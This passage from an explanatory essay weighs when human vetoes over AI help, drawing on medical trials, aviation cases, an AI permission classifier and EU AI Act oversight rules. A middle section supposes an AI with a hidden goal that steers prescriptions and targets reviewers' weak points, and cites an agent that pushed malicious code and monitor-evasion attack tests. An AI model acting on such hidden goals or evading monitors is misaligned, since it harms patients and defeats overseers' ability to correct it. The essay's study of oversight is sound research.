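Both analyses measure task performance, so their conclusions depend on the researchers having scored the right thing. The 2024 paper acknowledges that whether a human-AI team outperforms people working without AI may be the more useful standard where the AI does not share human values or where the law rules out full automation.

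### Doctors who can overrule an AI

Doctors are a better test than paid volunteers because they have expertise and are used to taking responsibility for decisions. The early results were discouraging. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without one, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

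Later trials found a larger benefit from the AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians and an AI each assessed a case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians were 85% accurate if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone was 90% accurate. The trial was too small to show that the clinicians did worse than the AI, but it gives no sign that their final say improved on the AI's accuracy.

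*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, with 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each wrote treatment plans for six cases that generalists would typically refer to specialists. They had no AI for two cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for the other two. AI improved their plans, but the plans still scored below those of the leading models alone. The physicians often left out good advice from the AI. If they had added all its suggestions to their own ideas, they would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the AI as they used it, because each had contributed something the other missed.

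The scoring favoured thorough plans, and a doctor may leave out a follow-up visit because it seems too obvious to write down. Part of the gap may therefore come from how people and models write.

In the same project's tests of AI systems by themselves, omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, made up more than 80% of severe errors. A veto can't fix an omission, because there is nothing to refuse. A doctor who writes the plan can add the missing test, but one who only approves or rejects the AI's orders would have to notice that it isn't there.

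The best evidence for letting doctors overrule an AI comes from the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) compared an AI's recommendations with what doctors had done for 6,928 past patients. They estimated that following the AI would have led to better outcomes overall, but that it had no advantage in some kinds of complex cases, such as those where the plausible treatments varied widely.

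They then gave complex cases to 228 critical care physicians and had a panel of five experts rate every possible treatment.

| Who decided | Optimal choices |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 47.1% |
| Physicians shown the AI's single recommendation | 56.3% |
| The AI's recommendation, always followed | 31.8% |

Letting physicians depart from the AI's advice nearly doubled the share of optimal choices. When the advice was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, such as a little more fluid than the AI proposed, and those adjusted plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further from the advice. A few said the AI had made them think harder about the patient. However, the improvement over unaided physicians could be due to chance, and physicians also copied the AI's exact plan more often, whether it was good or bad.

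This fits the earlier pattern, because the physicians were the better judges on these cases. It also shows that an average can hide where a veto is needed. Suppose an AI makes the best choice in 95% of ordinary cases and 32% of complex ones, while doctors alone manage 85% and 47%. If one case in ten is complex, the AI is right 88.7% of the time and the doctors 81.2%, so a hospital looking only at the averages would remove the doctors. If the AI decides the ordinary cases, and doctors who see its advice decide the complex ones and do as well as in the trial, overall accuracy rises to about 91%. The hospital has to recognise complex cases in advance, but some of the measures in the sepsis study, such as how many organ systems look abnormal, are available before anyone decides.

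### A machine that overrules the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US F-16 fighters reverses the usual arrangement by overriding the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Pilots can faint under high acceleration, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they don't notice the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

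Auto GCAS continuously predicts the aircraft's path from its position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it. A student pilot in Arizona fainted during a hard manoeuvre. Auto GCAS had already begun the recovery when the student came round and pulled harder.

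Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli division said it had saved at least that many, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory, which also helped develop the system, states in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98% of such fatal crashes.

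Like MCAS, Auto GCAS moves the controls without a command, but it saves pilots, partly because almost no pilot would dispute its purpose. It also waits until the last instant, which gives a conscious pilot every chance to pull up first, so a pilot who hasn't done so is probably in no state to judge. It then acts briefly, whereas MCAS activated repeatedly on a false reading while the pilots were flying competently.

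The tally counts only saves. It can't show how often the system pulled up needlessly, or how often a pilot wrongly overrode it.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 with two pilots were approaching the same point over southern Germany at 36,000 feet. Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision warning system. When two aircraft converge, their TCAS units exchange signals so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

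A single controller in Zurich was handling the whole sector from two workstations. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* records the argument in the Tupolev's cockpit. The copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction and told them the other aircraft was on their right, when it was coming from their left. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS instruction, killing all 71 people on board.

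The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's wrong instruction instead of the correct one from TCAS, but this was not reckless, because their flight manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS. The Boeing's crew had been taught the opposite. Either rule would have been safer if both crews had followed it, since TCAS can coordinate an escape only if both crews obey it. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau BFU, attributes the accident to incomplete and partly contradictory regulations as well as the crew's choice and the controller's late response.

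The investigators recommended that TCAS instructions take priority over a controller's. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, held that TCAS instructions come before everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

The 737 MAX pilots needed to overrule MCAS, while the pilots over Überlingen needed to obey TCAS. Always trusting people, or always trusting machines, would have been wrong in one of these cases. It matters more whether the person or the machine has better information. MCAS was relying on one faulty sensor, and the pilots could see that the nose was dropping. Over Überlingen, TCAS was exchanging signals with the other aircraft, while the controller was watching two screens and did not know what TCAS had told the crews. Designers can often work out in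 advance which will be better informed. Crews need to know this before an emergency, since those over Überlingen had only 36 seconds to act.

### What people added to the classifier

TCAS was useful that night because it did not depend on air traffic control. Its designers had insisted on this, and a 1967 specification for such systems already required it. The controller's other backups relied on ground equipment, and technicians doing maintenance had switched off the visual collision alert on his screen and the main telephone line. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call Zurich eleven times but could not get through.

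A second check is most useful when it fails in different cases from the first. The testers in Anthropic's study judged the same dangerous commands as the classifier, so we can calculate how much a person adds to a much better checker.

| | Testers refused | Testers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

If either side could block a command, the share stopped would rise from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%.

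If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused their usual 13.6% of the 116 commands it missed, or about 16, bringing the combined catch rate to 90.5%. They refused only 5% of them, a shortfall that would rarely occur by chance. The most likely explanation is that the commands the classifier missed looked less dangerous, so the testers were more likely to miss them too.

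The testers could have added far more. They refused 143 commands, more than the classifier missed. Without catching more overall, they could have brought the combined catch rate to 100% if their refusals had included every command the classifier missed. An organisation choosing a second reviewer should therefore care more about how many of the first reviewer's misses it catches than about its overall accuracy.

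If each session had 50 permission requests, testers would have read more than 52,000 requests to stop the six extra dangerous commands, or nearly 8,800 for each one. If they also refused harmless requests at the 3% rate at which ordinary Claude Code users refuse requests, they would have blocked about 260 harmless actions for each extra dangerous one. That could be worthwhile if each of the six commands would have destroyed a company's data, but in most work it would not be. However, the study did not test people reviewing requests after a working classifier had screened them. Someone who sees only a few doubtful cases might read them more carefully, or might relax because the classifier has already approved them.

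People do make usefully different errors from AI in other settings. In a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, reported in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups that mixed people and AI were more accurate than groups of either alone, because the two made systematically different mistakes. But these groups pooled several opinions, whereas a veto lets one person discard the machine's opinion, which is a poor way to combine two judgments if the machine is usually right.

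The second check could come from another AI model instead of a person. *First, do NOHARM* found that teams of models from different companies wrote safer medical plans than models reviewing their own work, as long as a strong model made the final decision. If a company wants a reviewer only because it makes different errors from the first model, using another company's model may cost less than using its own staff.

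### When the machine wants the wrong thing

None of the doctors in these trials faced an AI that was trying to harm the patient. Such an AI could be an excellent judge of medicine and still recommend the wrong drug, for instance because its training had rewarded it for favouring one manufacturer. Greater skill would make the problem worse, because the AI would be better at choosing patients for whom nobody would notice the wrong drug.

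When an AI has an unwanted goal, a less skilled reviewer can help by having a different goal, which accuracy scores don't measure. A second AI may share the first one's unwanted goal, but a person who wants the patient to recover won't. The volunteer maintainer who rejected the malicious code in the AI Security Institute incident was probably a worse programmer than the agent, but stopped it by refusing to be persuaded.

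Like insurance, a veto of this kind is a net loss in most years but can prevent a rare, large one. Suppose an AI is worth 100 a year to a hospital and mistaken vetoes waste 5 of that. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year that the AI has a harmful goal that would do 10,000 in damage if nobody stopped it, which is an expected loss of 100. A veto that would stop the AI half the time saves an expected 50, far more than the 5 it wastes. One that would stop it one time in 50 saves only 2, which is less than it wastes. The off-switch game gives a similar theoretical result, in which a reviewer who is hardly worth consulting about a reliable agent becomes valuable again once the stakes rise.

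Whether a veto helps depends on how likely the machine is to have a bad goal and how likely a person is to stop it, and nobody knows either probability. We can't estimate the second from error rates in ordinary work, because a machine with a bad goal can target the reviewer's weak points. Apollo Research tested this kind of targeting by inserting artificial attacks, built to find weaknesses, into records of real coding work. Anthropic's classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after the company strengthened it. Anthropic cautions that these attacks don't resemble ordinary traffic or Claude's own unprompted behaviour. Nobody has run a comparable test on human reviewers, who also have weak points that a capable agent could learn.

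Since an operator usually can't tell which kind of machine they have, it makes sense to separate the power to veto each decision from the power to suspend the whole system. The veto does harm when a machine with good goals is the better judge, while the power to suspend does almost no harm when nobody uses it. A hospital could give up the veto for routine prescriptions and keep the power to suspend the system. Its staff would then look for patterns, such as a drug the AI recommends more often than the evidence supports, because a pattern across 10,000 prescriptions can reveal a bad goal that no single prescription would.

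### Counting the overrides that did harm

Better trials could settle much of this, but they would have to record harmful overrides as carefully as helpful ones. People now tend to count whichever kind they were looking for. Auto GCAS has a tally of saves, accident reports describe overrides that went wrong, and studies of doctors often illustrate good judgement with an example. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), for instance, describes a physician who rightly rejected an AI's advice to start a thyroid drug before confirming the diagnosis, but one case can't show how many refusals were mistaken.

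A useful trial would record what the person would have done alone, what the machine advised, what the person finally decided, and what happened to the patient. Researchers could then classify each override as helpful, harmful or neither. If doctors overrule the AI in one case in ten, about 1,000 cases would yield 100 overrides, enough to estimate the harmful share to within roughly ten percentage points. The trial should also last for months, since people may come to trust a machine too much or lose the skill to question it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design such experiments.

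The hardest part of evaluating a human veto is finding out what would have happened without it. Researchers usually ask a panel of experts, as in the sepsis trial. That works while the experts know more than the machine, but once the machine is the better judge, they may mark its best decisions as errors and mistaken vetoes as helpful. Researchers would then have to compare outcomes by randomly assigning some cases to the machine alone and others to the machine with a human veto. They could start with decisions where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed.

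Even this would measure only the veto's value against honest errors. To measure its value against a bad goal, researchers would have to build one into an AI. They could train the AI to favour one manufacturer's drug for simulated patients, tell the doctors only that some of the systems in the trial might be faulty, and count how many doctors vetoed the biased prescriptions. The trial should also include an AI with no hidden goal, to show how much good advice the doctors reject after this warning.

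## What the law asks of human oversight, and who answers when it fails

Laws on human oversight can be meant to prevent harm or to keep someone answerable, and many don't make clear which. A hospital might keep a doctor's veto even if a trial showed that it made patients no safer, because patients want someone to answer for a bad decision.

A rule can assign responsibility or prevent harm without doing both. If a hospital makes a doctor sign every prescription an AI writes, and the doctor signs 400 an hour, each prescription has a responsible person's name on it, but the doctor catches few errors. Auto GCAS, the system that pulls F-16s away from the ground, prevents deaths without anyone deciding to act, so the pilot could hardly answer for its decision if it ever caused a crash. Green's complaint that an ineffective overseer makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable applies to rules like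 the hospital's.

### What Article 14 requires

The oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act cover "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses of AI in hiring, education, credit and policing. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could have foreseen. The provider is the company that develops the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

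Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. Providers can build them in, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to do five things. Suppose the system is an agent that ranks 300 job applicants and emails rejections to 250 of them:

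- **Understand and monitor the system.** The recruiter in charge should know its limits, for example that nobody tested it on applicants for care work, and be able to spot faults.
- **Stay aware of automation bias.** The recruiter should remember this tendency even after agreeing with the last 50 rankings.
- **Interpret the output correctly.** A score of 70 might mean that an applicant ranks above 70% of the others, which is different from a 70% chance of doing the job well.
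- **Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system.** The recruiter can interview someone the agent rejected.
- **Intervene or stop the system in a safe state.** If 120 rejections have gone out, the other 130 should stay unsent, even when the agent restarts.

Article 14 adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm in those settings.

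The five abilities cover most of what makes override meaningful, but Article 14 does not mention how much time the overseer has to act. The recruiter might have a working stop button but learn of the problem only after the last email has been sent.

The clause on automation bias is also weak. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the law as attempting to "de-bias" human oversight, but the law requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias. Awareness may not help much. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most silent defects even after the researchers warned them about the limits of the tests.

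One of the law's recitals, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, goes further on control and calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system itself can't override. These are close to the enforced stops that worked in Munirathinam's tests when agents ignored requests. Recitals explain a law's purpose but aren't binding by themselves.

### Dates, guidance and missing standards

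None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has requested and officially listed, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps updated, listed one published standard, on quality management.

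The standard on human oversight is still a draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the edition from the German standards body DIN, has clauses on several things Article 14 leaves out, including the overseer's reaction time, overload, and cases where people can't intervene in real time. It also has a clause on testing for automation bias. The public could comment until 7 October 2026, and the final version may differ.

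The people who write these clauses will decide what "effective" oversight means in practice. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal analysis of the AI Act, that the European committee's members come largely from industry. In November, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about the process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

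Official guidance is incomplete too. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, cover only which systems count as high-risk. Guidance on meeting the requirements is to follow, and neither set will be binding. In December 2025, Spain's AI agency published its own advice on human oversight (AESIA, 2025) for use until the standards arrive.

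Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that, under the draft guidelines, having a person involved has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. A company therefore can't avoid the rules by adding a reviewer who clicks "approve".

### How the duties fit AI agents

Many agents may fall outside Article 14. A coding agent that speeds up a shop's web page usually isn't high-risk, even if it could destroy the customer database. The law classifies systems largely by their intended use, and that use isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

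A general-purpose agent can still count as high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. A business that sets up a general-purpose agent to sift job applications can also take on the provider's duties.

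Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that providers of agents can meet those duties. Article 14 assumes that a person can follow the system's actions in real time and that stopping or reversing them is technically possible. But agents may act too fast for a person to follow, and they may take actions that can't be undone. Gardhouse and colleagues also think a kill switch is a poor fit, because someone has to specify in advance which events should trigger it.

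That last objection is right about automatic switches but less convincing about a button. A person can use one in a situation nobody foresaw, as the crew flying out of Denpasar did when they cut power to the trim motor. Making sure the system stops in a safe state is harder. Holding the unsent emails may be enough for the recruiting agent, but other agents may have no safe state unless their designers created one.

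Responsibility is also split among several companies. The underlying model's developer knows the most about it, the system's provider has to make oversight possible, and the deployer employs the overseer. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the developer doesn't have to disclose enough for the provider to make oversight possible. They also read the law as requiring providers to specify oversight measures without clearly requiring deployers to carry them out.

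A court might be stricter with deployers. Article 26 requires them to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that employs one reviewer when the instructions call for two would have trouble arguing that it had complied. But it could employ two and still give each of them 400 decisions an hour, which leaves nine seconds for each decision.

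### The moral crumple zone

When oversight fails, people tend to blame whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. Elish's cases included the crash of Air France Flight 447.

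The best-known example from AI is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. It detected an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left, then delayed braking for one second because Uber had added a delay to prevent reactions to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car maker's emergency braking while its software was driving.

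The driver, whose job was to take over if the software failed, was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide but found no basis for charging Uber, which settled with the victim's family. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* treats the driver as a "liability sponge" who took the blame for a badly designed system. That is only partly fair, because the driver did do something wrong. The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided it. But it also faulted Uber for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. The job Uber had created made such a lapse likely, and a few months earlier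 the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

Overseers can also face blame whichever way they decide. Htin describes social workers who use software to judge the risk to a child. If they overrule the software and the child comes to harm, people say they ignored the data, and if they follow it and it discriminates, people say they enforced the bias.

### Naming the role and equipping it

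Legislators could reduce this problem by deciding what the person is there to do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weakness and assume the combination will have the strengths of both, but the combination has problems of its own, such as automation bias.

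Crootof and colleagues list nine kinds of role a person might have. Some are meant to improve the outcome by correcting errors, keeping things running in an emergency, or slowing a process down. In others, the person gives reasons for a decision, protects the dignity of the people it affects, or takes responsibility for it. The roles have different requirements. To correct errors, a person needs information that the machine lacks and time to use it. Someone who explains a decision to a rejected applicant needs to know the reasons and be able to talk to the applicant, but may not need to be a better judge than the machine.

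A recruiter who can't catch the agent's errors may still be worth keeping, because rejected applicants then have a person to appeal to. But the employer shouldn't count the recruiter as a safeguard against those errors.

Once lawmakers have named the role, Crootof and colleagues want them to regulate the whole system of person and machine, including its design, staffing and working conditions. They point to the rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as models, and to the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example to avoid. The final Act kept nearly the same list of what overseers must be able to do and still doesn't separate the roles.

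Courts could push in the same direction when they decide who pays for an accident. Under a test many American courts use, a precaution is worth taking if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Failing to take such a precaution is negligent. Htin explains that the test doesn't work when the precaution would require a doctor to check a pattern in a scan that no human eye can see. The burden of that precaution is effectively infinite, so either nobody was negligent or the court blames someone in hindsight.

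Htin would apply the test to the organisation's choices instead. Suppose a hospital's AI has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, and training staff on its typical failures would halve that chance. The training would prevent an expected $50,000 in losses a year, so the hospital would be negligent if it refused to spend $30,000 on it. After an accident that nobody could explain, a court would also presume that the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk.

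This puts the cost on those who can change the system. But following a standard mostly shows that a company took the required steps. Boeing's four assumptions about pilots were wrong even though they were consistent with FAA guidance.

### Weapons

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. The current version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human in the loop. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, then let it select each target.

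The wording is as vague as the "positive human control" that meant so little for Patriot crews, but the directive also sets more specific requirements. The armed forces must test these weapons under realistic conditions, train the operators, and make the controls easy for them to understand. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. One exception is for human-supervised defences that protect bases or vehicles from attacks too fast or too numerous to handle by hand, which is much the same job Patriot was doing when it shot down friendly aircraft.

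No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had called for a binding one by 2026. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, but the main discussions take place in a Geneva group that works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The group's mandate was to work out elements of a possible agreement and report to a conference scheduled for November 2026. Countries would still have to negotiate and ratify a treaty based on those elements. They have argued for years over whether it should require human "control", as many want, or "judgement", the word the United States prefers.

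The main dispute about AI in the 2026 Iran war concerns software that helps people choose targets, so neither the directive nor most of these talks would settle it. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven, made by the software company Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

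The organisations involved have given different answers:

- The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November.
- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).
- Anthropic's Claude was reportedly part of the system at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

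All of these could be true at once. If the records still listed the building as a military site, the software could have worked as designed and a person could have approved the strike in good faith. The public can learn whom to hold responsible from the statement that "a human makes the final decision," but to know whether that person could have prevented the deaths, it would also need to know what they were shown and how long they had. A single reviewer handling a thousand targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams working in parallel would have nearly half an hour for each, but the extra time would be little help if they had only the outdated records.

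### Utah's graded alternative

A regulator can also reduce human checking in stages as evidence builds up. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

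| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before it is issued |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The physician first approves each prescription before it is issued and later audits them, so nobody has to stay alert through thousands of routine approvals. The early reviews also provide evidence about the error rate. If the physician approves all of the first 100, we can be 95% confident that they would object to fewer than 3% of such prescriptions. But if the physician notices only half of the bad ones, the true error rate could be nearly 6%. Utah could test how many the physician notices by inserting some deliberately wrong prescriptions in the first stage, where the physician can still stop them, and telling the physician afterwards.

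Sampling finds problems slowly. If one prescription in 100 is wrong, a physician who checks 20 a week and never misses an error has only an 18% chance of finding one in a given week. That is acceptable for a skin cream that a patient can stop using, but it would be a bad way to supervise insulin doses.

### Testing the overseer

An inspector can check that a stop button works by pressing it, but it is much harder to find out whether a tired recruiter would press it for the right reason. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that a requirement like Article 14's is hard to check with traditional compliance tests. A signature doesn't even show that a person did the work. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having an AI do the grading.

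A rule that tested oversight would first require the organisation to state the overseer's job. If the job is to explain decisions or hear appeals, an inspector can talk to the people affected. If the job is to prevent harm, the organisation should have to show that its overseers prevent it under normal working conditions. An independent tester could plant errors in their work, as in the experiment proposed for developers who use coding agents, and also record whether the overseers acted in time.

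The rule would also need a pass mark that rises with the stakes. To show with 95% confidence that its overseers catch at least 90% of serious errors, an organisation would need them to catch 29 in a row, or to take a longer test if they missed any. A bank or a hospital could run a test of that size. Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, would almost certainly miss one within the first few. The organisation should repeat the test whenever it changes the AI or the overseers' workload, since either change could invalidate the old result.

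An organisation that fails a test should have to limit what the AI can do or add another safeguard before carrying on. It should not be able to pass by dismissing the reviewer who missed the error, because then the test would only give it another person to blame.
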